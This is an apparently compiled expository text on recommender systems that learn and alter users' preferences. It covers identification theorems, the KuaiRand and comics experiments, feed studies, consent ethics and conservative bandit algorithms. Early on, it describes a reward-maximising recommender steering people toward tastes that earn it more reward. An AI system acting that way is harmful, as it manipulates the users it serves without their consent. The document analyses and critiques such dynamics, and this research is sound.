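These theorems concern a single long sequence of rounds, here one person's history. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) proves that roughly d²L² random rounds are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 attributes (d) and a memory of ten rounds (L), that is 40,000 rounds. Someone who watched 100 videos a day would take more than a year to reach that number, even if every video were chosen at random. A platform could instead pool many people's histories, but it would have to assume that all their tastes change by the same rule.

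Choi and colleagues' algorithm shows random items for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds, estimates the effects, and then commits to the sequence of items with the highest predicted total reward. In a million rounds, about 10,000 would be random, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The average reward in those rounds is zero, because a random item is as likely to go against a person's taste as to match it. Total regret is also on the order of T^(2/3).

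The reward contains no penalty for changing people, so in the second phase the system uses the estimates from the first to move people towards tastes that will earn it more reward later.

### Why good personalisation makes poor records

Suppose a platform has recorded 10,000 rounds, showing topic B in 1 per cent of them and topic A in the rest. After each round, it measures how far the person's taste has shifted, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error of its estimate of B's effect is σ/√100, or σ/10. If it had shown B in half the rounds, the standard error would be σ/√5,000, or about σ/71, which is about seven times smaller with the same number of records. With only these two topics and no memory, the eigenvalues are the numbers of rounds that showed each topic, so λ_min is 100 in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

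If B's share were 1 per cent, the platform would need 500,000 rounds to match the precision of the equal split. But as the estimates of a recommender that personalises well improve, it shows B less and less often to anyone who seems to prefer A. Once it stops showing B, further records add nothing to λ_min. Some controllers vary their actions to prevent this.

Personalisation also affects who sees B. Suppose B draws the 10 per cent of people who like it closer by 0.2 and pushes everyone else away by 0.1, as biased assimilation would suggest. Showing B to everyone would shift tastes by −0.07 on average. If the recommender shows B only to people who like it, the estimated shift will approach 0.2. More records of the same kind will shrink the standard error, but the estimate will still be wrong for the other 90 per cent.

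### When an item's effect depends on the person

In the linear model, an item pushes everyone's taste in the same direction by the same amount. Modeling biased assimilation requires a rule in which the effect depends on the person's existing taste. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2025) study such rules in *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems*. In these rules, items multiply the hidden state that they change.

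Looking back over L rounds is much harder here, because the effect of today's item depends on yesterday's item, whose effect depended on the one before. The regression needs a separate variable for each combination of past attributes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with L. For items with five attributes, the table gives the leading term in the number of random rounds the theorems require.

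| Memory length L | Same effect on everyone, d²L² | Effect depends on taste, (d+1)^(L+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 216 |
| 5 | 625 | 46,656 |
| 10 | 2,500 | about 363 million |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the last column also leaves out a further factor that grows exponentially. The 2026 tutorial tightens the error bound from about (d+1)^(L+1)/√T to about √((d+1)^(L+1)/T), but the required sample still grows exponentially with the memory length L. A shorter memory is enough if the effects of items fade quickly, though recovering the matrices themselves requires L to be at least twice the number of dimensions of hidden taste. Five dimensions therefore require L to be at least 10, which is the bottom row.

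The exponential growth may come from the method rather than the problem. With five attributes and five dimensions of taste, the model's matrices contain fewer than 200 numbers, and the regression needs millions of variables only because it estimates every combination separately. According to the tutorial, researchers understand the best achievable rates much less well for bilinear systems than for linear ones. The tutorial also proves that the exponential term disappears if the system observes the state directly. A platform that could measure tastes well, perhaps by asking people, would therefore need far fewer rounds.

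Under such a rule, whether a person's tastes remain stable depends on which items they see, and some sequences could push their tastes further and further. For their theorems, Sattar and colleagues also assume that no sequence of the items used in the experiment does this. The assumption is awkward when studying people, because whether it holds is one of the things an experimenter would most want to find out beforehand.

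### KuaiRand: a million random videos

Some platforms have already run experiments of this kind and published the records. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. The researchers randomly selected over 200,000 users and prepared a pool of 7,583 videos. Each time the app recommended a list of videos to one of these users between 22 April and 8 May 2022, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video in the list with a random video from the pool. The users did not know about the replacements. Gao and colleagues withhold the probability for commercial reasons.

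The published data include only the 27,285 users who had received at least ten random videos, which favours heavy users. The data contain 1,186,059 insertions of random videos, about 43 per person, alongside some 322 million ordinary recommendations over a month. For each video, they record 12 kinds of response, including clicks, viewing time and presses of a "hate" button.

Gao and colleagues do not report whether the insertions harmed users. They mention only that online tests in general risk hurting engagement, which would harm the platform. One could use the recorded responses to roughly compare how people received random and ordinary videos, but that would not show whether the insertions changed anyone's tastes.

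The dataset is designed to measure what people like without the bias of a recommender's choices, and it is less suited to measuring how their tastes change. Each video in the pool appeared about 156 times on average, so an estimate of one video's effect would have a standard error of around σ/12. Grouping videos by topic would reduce this error. A more serious problem is that the ordinary recommender kept choosing the videos shown between the random ones. If someone enjoyed a random video and the recommender responded with similar ones, the data show the combined effect of the video and that response. Long runs of random videos would separate the two effects but make the experiment much more intrusive.

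Learning from KuaiRand exposes nobody to a new experiment. The insertions were also milder than the probes a reward-maximising system might choose, because the app made them at a fixed rate and did not target people who seemed easy to influence. But the users had no chance to refuse, and reusing the records does not change that. A platform also cannot rely on one past experiment indefinitely. Gao and colleagues point out that videos on the app go out of date very quickly, so a user model that depends on random exposure will need new records from further experiments on people. Reuse reduces the number of experiments but does not end them for a platform that needs a regular supply of such records.

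For two earlier datasets, researchers asked people to rate random items. In Yahoo!R3, 5,400 people rated ten items each, and in Coat, 290 people rated 16 each. Neither dataset records when people gave their ratings, so neither can show tastes changing. Yahoo's news data and the Open Bandit dataset record times but leave out users' identities. Of the datasets that Gao and colleagues compare, only KuaiRand lets researchers follow the same people over time, and those people did not know they were in an experiment.

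## Learning from volunteers: the comics experiment of 2023

Kuaishou's users could not refuse the random videos in their feeds. A platform that wants to know how recommendations change people could instead pay volunteers and experiment only on them. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment of this kind with comic strips. They tested whether a person's enjoyment of each kind of item stays the same whatever they have seen before, as many recommendation algorithms assume.

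### The same comics in two orders

Liu and colleagues recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 comics and rated how much they enjoyed each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, each representing a genre: family, gag, office, conservative politics and liberal politics. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on every comic and answer questions that checked their attention, such as how many characters a comic showed. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed these checks. They received $7.50 for a session of less than half an hour.

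The researchers chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them beforehand. They reasoned that tastes in music might be too settled for a few recommendations to change. This choice made changes easier to detect, but the effects may not be the same size for subjects that people care about more.

Participants joined one of seven groups at random. In one group, 74 people picked the genre of each comic themselves, and in four others an algorithm picked it in response to their ratings. The test of changing preferences uses the remaining two groups, which saw the same 50 comics in different orders:

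- 40 people saw them in a cycle, with one comic from each genre in turn, ten times over.
- 38 people saw them in blocks, with all ten comics from one genre before the next genre began.

If earlier comics had no effect on enjoyment, the two groups' average ratings for each genre should be about the same. Because the researchers set both orders in advance, a participant's ratings could not influence which comics came next, as they can in data from ordinary recommender systems.

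### The permutation test

For each genre k, Liu and colleagues averaged each person's ten ratings, averaged those figures within each group, and took the difference:

τ_k = average in the cyclic group − average in the block group.

A positive τ_k means that people enjoyed the genre more in the cyclic order. Some difference will arise by chance, because one group will happen to contain more generous raters. A *permutation test* measures how large such chance differences tend to be. If order has no effect, each person would have given the same ratings in either group, so the group labels are interchangeable. The test shuffles the labels, here 10,000 times, and recalculates τ_k after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

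Suppose three people in one group have average ratings of 8, 7 and 6, and three in the other have 5, 4 and 3. The group averages differ by 3. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two labelled groups of three, and only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1.

Testing five genres creates five chances of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues used Holm's correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below one fifth of the accepted error rate, the next below one quarter, and so on. The table shows τ_k for everyone and for two subgroups. Heavy readers are those who read comics daily.

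| Genre | Everyone (78) | Light readers (45) | Heavy readers (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | 0.573 | 1.475 | −0.664 |
| Conservative politics | 0.445 | 1.274 | −0.694 |
| Family | 0.290 | 0.784 | −0.394 |
| Gag | 0.132 | 0.635 | −0.556 |
| Office | 0.047 | 0.552 | −0.647 |

Among all 78 people, the effects for the two political genres and family comics were statistically significant, but those for the other two genres were not. Liu and colleagues accepted an error rate of 0.1. At the more usual 0.05, the effect for family comics, with a p-value of 0.025, would not have been significant either.

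### When the average has the wrong sign

Light readers rated every genre higher in the cyclic order, and heavy readers rated every genre higher in blocks. A user model fitted to the pooled data would predict that moving liberal comics from blocks to a cycle raises a heavy reader's rating by 0.573, but the estimate for heavy readers alone is a fall of 0.664. The pooled effect is positive in all five genres, so a recommender based on it would cycle genres for everyone. On these estimates, heavy readers' ratings would be about 0.59 lower on average than with blocks.

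The pooled effect also depends on who volunteers. If h is the share of heavy readers, then approximately

τ_pooled = h τ_heavy + (1 − h) τ_light.

The share h was 0.42 among the 78 volunteers. For liberal comics, the pooled effect would be zero at h = 0.69 and −0.45 at h = 0.9. An app for comics fans might well have an h of 0.9. Such an app could run a flawless experiment on these volunteers and still get the sign of the effect wrong for its users as a whole.

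The app could correct for this by estimating the effect in each subgroup and weighting the results to match its own users. But that works only for traits it has measured, and only if heavy readers who use the app respond like heavy readers who sign up for paid studies. The reversal is also a reason not to fit a single linear model of changing tastes to many people's pooled histories, because such a model assumes that everyone's tastes change by the same rule.

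### How firm the comics results are

The same 33 heavy readers rated all five genres, so agreement across the genres is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. If the 16 heavy readers in the block group happened to be generous raters, all five differences would be negative.

The published figures suggest that this is a real risk. For total ratings in the cyclic group, Liu and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 216 to 417, out of a possible 450. The interval is no narrower for the larger group that chose its own genres, so it appears to describe how much individuals vary. If so, the standard deviation is about one point per comic, and the difference between the two groups' average ratings would then have a standard error of about 0.25. The actual difference, over all 50 comics, was 0.30.

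The reported p-values are smaller than expected given this variation between people. They look more like the result of treating every rating as independent, which is how Liu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals. For family comics, the interval runs from 0.042 to 0.549, which implies a standard error of 0.13. A difference of 0.290 would then have a p-value of about 0.025, which matches the reported value. The paper describes a test that shuffled people, keeping each person's ratings together, and that test should have given a larger p-value. Reanalysing the public data could show whether the ratings were treated as independent.

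The gap between light and heavy readers averages about 1.5 points over the genres, which is roughly three standard errors if individual variation is similar in both subgroups. That is hard to attribute to chance, although the split was a follow-up analysis. The heavy readers' preference for blocks is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. It is fairly likely that the two groups respond differently, but less certain that heavy readers prefer blocks.

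Even a much larger version of this experiment would show that order matters but not how. The two sequences contain only ten of the 25 possible pairs of consecutive genres, counting repeats. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a random order, which would cover all 25. The groups guided by algorithms saw more varied sequences, but the algorithms chose comics based on earlier ratings.

Lower ratings may also reflect boredom rather than a change in taste. Someone tired of political cartoons after ten in a row may enjoy them again the next morning, but the experiment had no second session to test this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely read 50 comics in one sitting.

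### What payment can and cannot buy

A study with about 240 heavy readers in each group would reduce the standard error of the average effect on them to 0.1, if people varied as much as they did in this experiment. Payments would come to about $3,600. A company could also afford a longer study, though it would cost more.

The harder problem is that some changes are too harmful to produce on purpose. No responsible researcher would turn volunteers into compulsive viewers or conspiracy theorists to measure how many recommendations that takes. Data from volunteers will therefore contain few examples of the harmful changes a manipulative recommender might cause, and platform records have a similar gap.

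Slow changes are easier to study. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues changed the feeds of 9,386 consenting adults for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' usual ranking. The others each received one of five alternatives, and no participant knew which ranking they had. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets.

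Averaged over the five alternatives, the main outcome, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so this equals about two and a half years of growth. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

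A study of 78 people could not detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. But the larger study's results are also hard to generalize, because it could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and 62 per cent of its sample were Democrats or leaned that way. The first survey drew 16,823 responses and the last only 3,739, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between rankings. The study measured the average effect of each ranking, not the effect of one post on one person, which a user model would need to predict the effects of a new policy. Because the last survey took place while the alternative rankings were still running, it cannot show whether the change outlasted them.

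Some effects do last. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Linear models in which every effect fades would not capture a change like this. Opinions on current issues also shifted, but party allegiance did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

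### Experiments without specific consent

The best-known experiment on unwitting users is the Facebook study by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014). For one week in January 2012, they hid some posts with positive words from the feeds of one group of users, and some with negative words from the feeds of another. Each time a feed loaded, each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, they hid a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects.

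The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. At the rate for the comics experiment, two groups that size would cost nearly $600,000, whereas a platform's own users cost it almost nothing.

*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a study of automated responses to abuse on social networks, gives two reasons besides cost to avoid asking people to take part: those who agree may differ from other users, and people may behave differently if they know about the study. Its reviewers accepted the networks' terms of service as sufficient transparency. Kramer and colleagues had likewise treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected to this and to the lack of meaningful outside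 ethical review.

The Common Rule is the main US federal policy on consent to research. Verma (2014), editor of the journal that published the Facebook study, responded to criticism of it in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that the rule makes informed consent and a chance to opt out best practice in most instances, but that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow it. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

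Where the rule does apply, researchers can ask for a waiver. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) summarises the conditions as extremely low risk and difficulty obtaining consent. A trial to find out whether someone is malleable fits the first condition poorly, because nobody knows how much the trial will change them until it is over.

Experiments on unwitting users have continued. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes one in which about a million people saw Facebook posts with supportive comments, opposing comments, both or neither. To study effects on beliefs, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment on Prolific, a site where people sign up for paid studies.

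The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) defends some experiments of this kind. It argues that if a company would otherwise impose an untested change on everyone, trying it on some people first, even without their consent, can be more ethical. This is persuasive for a redesign the company was going to release anyway, but much weaker for a probe. In the ten-round example, a recommender that could not learn from a trial would never show the immersive item, so without the experiment nobody would see it.

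### When an algorithm designs the experiment

An algorithm that explores chooses experimental conditions as it runs, often separately for each user, whereas researchers chose the conditions of the Facebook study in advance. Bird, Barocas and colleagues call this autonomous experimentation in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), and apply three principles of research ethics to it: protecting users' autonomy, minimising their risk and distributing that risk fairly. They argue that its particular risks have received too little attention and question whether some common safeguards work for this kind of experiment.

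Consent is harder to use as a safeguard when an algorithm chooses the conditions during the experiment, because nobody can describe them to participants in advance. The comics experiment suggests a partial solution. Its four algorithms chose comics for 164 volunteers, but only from five genres of ordinary newspaper-style humour and political cartoons. People can reasonably agree to see whatever sequence an algorithm produces if every possible sequence is acceptable.

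Fair distribution depends on what counts as a burden. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. They prove that learning from a majority can greatly increase a minority's regret, and that no algorithm can always avoid this. If the burden is lost reward, as they measure it, then in the ten-round example it falls on the seven in ten people who are not malleable, since each loses 0.2 in the trial. The three in ten whose tastes change appear to gain 3.4 each.

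Volunteers can spare users some of these trials. Liu and colleagues found that one survey question, about how often someone reads comics, separated people who responded differently to the same sequence. If a similar question could identify malleable people in the ten-round example, the recommender would not need to try the immersive item on anyone to identify them. It would show malleable people the item from the first round and average 6.02 instead of 5.88. The same three in ten people would still change.

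## A limit on losses during exploration: the Conservative UCB algorithm

A platform that cannot learn enough from old records or volunteers may experiment on its ordinary users and limit how much it can lose. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a small sum for every click on its website. Its manager wants an algorithm to find more profitable content, but the company cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time. The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, tries new content only after the old content has earned enough to cover the possible loss.

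### Bandits and upper confidence bounds

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a system repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees the reward of that action only. Each action has a fixed average reward, which the system doesn't know at first. The system's actions can't change these averages, so the model can't represent preference dynamics. The comics experiment tested the assumption that the averages are fixed and found some evidence against it.

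The system has to divide its rounds between the action that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, scores each action by the highest average reward that the data leave plausible, and then chooses the action with the highest score. A common version of the score for action i is

(average reward of i so far) + √(2 ln t / n_i),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n_i is the number of times the system has chosen i. After 425 rounds, an article that has averaged 0.5 over 400 showings scores 0.67, and one that has averaged 0.4 over 25 showings scores 1.10. UCB shows the second article even though its results so far are worse. If the article is in fact poor, its score will fall as the data accumulate, and UCB will show it less often.

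UCB learns actively, although it does not calculate the value of information as a Bayes-adaptive planner does. It favours actions whose rewards are uncertain, so many of its early choices are probes. It tries every action several times before it can dismiss any, which is why Zonlex's manager is reluctant to use it.

### The constraint and the budget

Wu and colleagues single out one action as the default, with average reward μ₀, and call the number of alternatives K. If μ(a_s) is the average reward of the action in round s, the constraint is

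μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every round t.

The parameter α is the fraction of the default's reward that the company is willing to lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. The exploration budget is the amount by which the left side of the constraint exceeds the right, and it must never fall below zero. Earlier algorithms met this kind of constraint only at the end of a fixed period, so they could lose heavily at the start.

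In each round, Conservative UCB goes through these steps:

1. For each alternative, it computes the average reward so far and a margin of error, which narrows as trials accumulate. The average plus the margin is the action's upper bound. The average minus the margin is its lower bound, or zero if that would be negative. Both bounds for the default are μ₀, which the company knows from long use.
2. It proposes the action with the highest upper bound, as UCB would.
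3. It calculates a pessimistic estimate of the budget after the proposed action. Writing λ for an action's current lower bound, the estimate is ξ_t = λ(a₁) + … + λ(a_{t−1}) + λ(proposed action) − (1 − α) μ₀ t.
4. If ξ_t is zero or more, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the default.

Suppose the default gives an average reward of 0.5 and α is 0.1. The constraint then requires an average of 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action has a lower bound of zero, so trying it uses 0.45 of the budget. The budget is 0.40 after eight default rounds, which is too little, and 0.45 after nine, so the first trial can take place in round ten.

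One result barely narrows the margin. With four alternatives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and the tighter of the two margins that Wu and colleagues give, an action that averages 0.6 needs about 48 trials before its lower bound rises above zero. Until then, every trial counts as a loss of 0.45 and has to wait for nine more default rounds. The algorithm therefore tries an alternative in one round out of ten at first, similar to an A/B test on 10 per cent of a site's visitors, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies.

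Exploration speeds up later because step 3 revalues all past trials at the latest lower bound. After 100 trials that average 0.6, the lower bound is about 0.18, so the algorithm now values those trials at 18 in total, up from zero. Once an action's lower bound passes 0.45, every further use of it adds to the budget.

### What the constraint costs

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round and regret after n rounds is at most on the order of

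√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

L comes from the margins of error and grows only logarithmically with n and 1/δ. It is unrelated to the memory length in the linear model of tastes. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, and the second is the regret the constraint adds.

The second term depends on the number of default rounds needed. If an action's average reward is Δ below the best, UCB stops choosing it after about 4L/Δ² trials. This limits the total shortfall from the alternatives, even when it is calculated from pessimistic estimates of their rewards. Each default round offsets αμ₀ of the shortfall, so the number of default rounds is the shortfall divided by αμ₀. Each of those rounds loses Δ₀, the gap between the default and the best action. The extra loss is therefore small when the default is close to the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse.

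A simpler approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget could cover the most that UCB might lose in all n rounds, then explores freely. This multiplies regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB adds an almost fixed amount. The table compares the two for four alternatives, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds n | UCB with no constraint | Conservative UCB | BudgetFirst |
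|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 280 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 40,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,080 | 400,000 |

The logarithms matter over short periods. For 10,000 rounds, L is about 18, which raises the second term from 80 to about 1,450. If the best action has an average reward of 0.6, a company that never explored would lose only 1,000 in that time. The bound shows how the loss grows, but it is too loose to estimate the actual loss over 10,000 rounds.

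BudgetFirst does badly partly because it saves more than it needs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that as UCB learns, it begins to earn more than the constraint requires. Its shortfall therefore peaks and then shrinks, and the savings only have to cover the peak. That takes on the order of K/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) default rounds, or about 530 if the best action's average reward is 0.6, however long the algorithm runs afterwards. With this smaller reserve, saving first is about as good as any method can be in the worst case. But calculating the reserve requires knowing Δ₀, the gap between the best action and the default, and a company usually experiments because it doesn't know that gap. When Δ₀ is unknown, Yang and colleagues go back to checking a pessimistic budget in every round.

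### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that meets the constraint on average, there are some average rewards for which its expected regret is at least about

K/(51αμ₀) or √(Kn)/7.2, whichever is larger.

The first of these comes from actions that are hard to tell apart from the default. Suppose the average reward of each of the K alternatives is Δ lower than the default's, but the algorithm must make sure that none of them is Δ higher. This takes at least 1/(4Δ²) trials of each alternative, which together lose at least K/(4Δ). The constraint allows a total loss of αμ₀n, so if Δ is as small as K/(4αμ₀n), testing every alternative would use up the whole allowance, and the algorithm may have to leave some of them insufficiently tested. If one of those was actually better by Δ, missing it loses Δ in each of the n rounds, or K/(4αμ₀)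 in total. The argument works even if the company checks the constraint only at the end.

The upper and lower bounds depend on n, K, α and μ₀ in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors, but their values differ greatly. For four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the lower bound is only 28. Yang and colleagues point out that the first part of Wu and colleagues' bound requires Δ₀ to be large compared with αμ₀. Yang and colleagues' more general bound shrinks towards the ordinary regret of UCB as the default approaches the best action.

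### Simulations with a shrinking allowance

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated actions. The default had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and the other three had 0.4. Each result is an average of about 4,000 runs. In the first experiment, they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB's losses grew relative to UCB's as α approached zero, because a smaller α leaves a smaller budget for exploration.

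| α | A default round adds | An untried action costs | Default rounds before the first trial | Trials possible in 10,000 rounds at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 999 | 10 |

At α = 0.01, dividing 100 trials among four alternatives gives each one 25, about half of the 48 needed to raise a good action's lower bound above zero. The algorithm will usually play the default for nearly the whole period and lose about 0.1 per round. At α = 0, it never tries an alternative.

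In the second experiment, α stayed at 0.1 while the number of rounds grew, and Conservative UCB's average regret per round eventually came close to UCB's. A version that had to learn the default's reward did only slightly worse than one that knew it. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret at the end but broke the constraint in the early rounds.

### Less pessimistic budgets

Most of the delay comes from the way the algorithm estimates its budget. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that was given the true budget, and its regret was almost the same as UCB's. A real system doesn't have the true budget, but it can estimate it better from the rewards it has received. Garcelon and colleagues add up those rewards and subtract one margin for luck, instead of valuing each past trial at its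 own lower bound. When UCB's first choice is too risky, their algorithm also looks for another promising option within the budget before using the default.

They tested the two changes on 70 simulated problems, each with ten actions and a million rounds. Even in the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, it reduced regret by more than 51 per cent. The new budget estimate alone reduced it by 43 per cent.

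Du, Wang and Huang (2020) drop the margin in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. Wu and colleagues' constraint applies to the average rewards of the chosen actions and can fail with probability δ, so bad luck could still push actual revenue below the limit. Du and colleagues apply the constraint to the rewards actually received, and their algorithm always meets it. Before each trial, the algorithm adds up the rewards so far and goes ahead only if the total would still be high enough if the trial yielded nothing. The default's reward must be known, or at least fall within a known range.

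In the earlier example, this algorithm also runs nine default rounds before the first trial. But if that trial yields a reward of 0.4, the algorithm needs only one more default round before the second trial, instead of nine. The extra regret from the constraint also no longer grows with the number of rounds.

Garcelon and colleagues also consider relaxing the constraint so that the company checks it only at intervals. If the company checks every 100 rounds, with a default of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the algorithm can make ten trials immediately and play the default for the other 90 rounds. That makes little difference to the company's revenue at the checkpoint. But if all 100 rounds involve one new user, that person's first ten recommendations could all be experiments.

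### Personalised recommendations

Zonlex shows everyone the same content, whereas a recommender takes account of who is visiting. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the visitor. A list of features describes each combination of person and item, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are the same for everyone, so a trial on one person also improves predictions for others. The default is now a baseline policy, such as the company's current recommender, which may choose different items for different people.

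The algorithm keeps a set of weights that are consistent with the data. It proposes the item that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and shows it only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable ones. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the algorithm resorts to the baseline a limited number of times, however long it runs. They simulated 100 actions described by four features, with the tenth-best action as the baseline. Over the first 1,000 rounds, their algorithm never broke the constraint, while the ordinary version of UCB for this setting often did, especially at small α.

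Garcelon and colleagues tested their improved algorithm using 19,181 people's ratings of the same 40 jokes. The algorithm had to learn the taste of a simulated new user drawn from this group, and its regret was less than half that of Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm. But each simulated user was given a joke from the set 100,000 times, and their average rating of each joke never changed. A real listener would tire of the jokes long before that, so the test provides little evidence about how the algorithm would perform with people whose preferences respond to what they see.

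### What the budget does and does not protect

A limit on lost reward reduces experimentation at first. When α is 0.1, at least nine out of ten early rounds use the default. But Conservative UCB has the same upper bound as UCB on how often it tries each inferior action, about 4L/Δ² times. If the system runs long enough, the limit on lost reward mostly postpones trials instead of preventing them.

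Suppose the recommender in the ten-round example has already learned the payoffs from other people and has a separate budget for each person, with α = 0.1. The immersive item yields 0.3 the first time, which is 0.15 short of the required 0.45, so three default rounds build up enough budget to cover the shortfall. A recommender that plans ahead would try the item in round four. Its expected total would be 5.52, compared with 5.88 if it could try the item in round one. It would still change three people in ten, but three rounds later.

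After a malleable person's preferences have changed, each showing of the immersive item yields a reward of 0.9 and adds 0.45 to the budget, nine times as much as a default round adds. If one budget covers many users, the reward from people whose preferences have changed allows further experiments on others.

The proofs for the standard algorithm assume that average rewards stay fixed, but Wu and colleagues also give a version in which the rewards of the alternatives can change in any way. This version counts the rewards received and plays the default whenever a reward of zero from an alternative would break the constraint. The constraint then holds even if people's tastes for the alternatives change, but the added regret is on the order of KL²/(αμ₀)² instead of KL/(αμ₀). The default's reward must still stay the same. If a trial makes people enjoy the default less, going back to it may not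 rebuild the budget immediately. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses this problem.

Even when all the assumptions hold, these methods guarantee only that the total reward won't fall more than a set fraction below the default's. Most versions guarantee this with high probability, and Du and colleagues' version guarantees it with certainty. If a company applies the constraint to all its users together, the total is summed over everyone. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 people served once each, it can give 900 of them the default and the other 100 something worthless, and still meet the constraint exactly. The personalised version also sums rewards over all rounds, regardless of who is served. Its estimates are least certain for kinds of people it has rarely served, which makes UCB more likely to experiment on them, and the constraint doesn't prevent it from running most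 of its experiments on the same few people.

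## Budgets when an experiment has lasting effects: conservative reinforcement learning

Conservative UCB returns to its default action whenever the budget runs low, and each round of that action adds the same amount to the budget. This works only if the default yields as much reward after an experiment as it did before, which may not be true if the experiment has changed the person.

The experiment on X's feed suggests that restoring a default may not undo a change in people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The two groups had different habits to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that the change is permanent. Still, a platform could not rely on restoring the old feed to reverse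 the effects of an unwelcome experiment.

### When the default stops rebuilding the budget

Suppose the default yields 0.5 per round and the budget requires an average of 0.45. A trial leaves someone tired of recommendations, so the default yields only 0.4 in the next round, and the gap from 0.5 then shrinks by a tenth each round. The first default round after the trial takes 0.05 out of the budget instead of adding 0.05. The budget keeps falling for seven rounds and takes 17 rounds in all to return to its level just after the trial. The after-effects reduce the total yield by 1.0, which a bandit budget ignores. If the person never recovered, every later default round would take another 0.05 out of the budget.

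In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon and colleagues restate the constraint for Markov decision processes, in which actions change the state. They reject three versions before settling on a fourth:

- The system could compare the long-run average rewards of the policies it has used with that of the baseline. But a policy with an excellent long-run average may earn little for a long time from the current state.
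- It could compare the rewards it received with those the baseline would have received. Even the best possible policy can fail this test through bad luck.
- It could compare expected rewards, averaged over all the ways its learning might have gone. It has only one history to learn from, so it can't estimate this average reliably.

The version they adopt treats the sequence of policies the system has used, μ_t, as if someone had fixed it in advance. With s₁ as the starting state and π_b as the baseline policy, it requires

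E[r₁ + … + r_t | s₁, μ_t] ≥ (1 − α) E[r₁ + … + r_t | s₁, π_b] for every round t.

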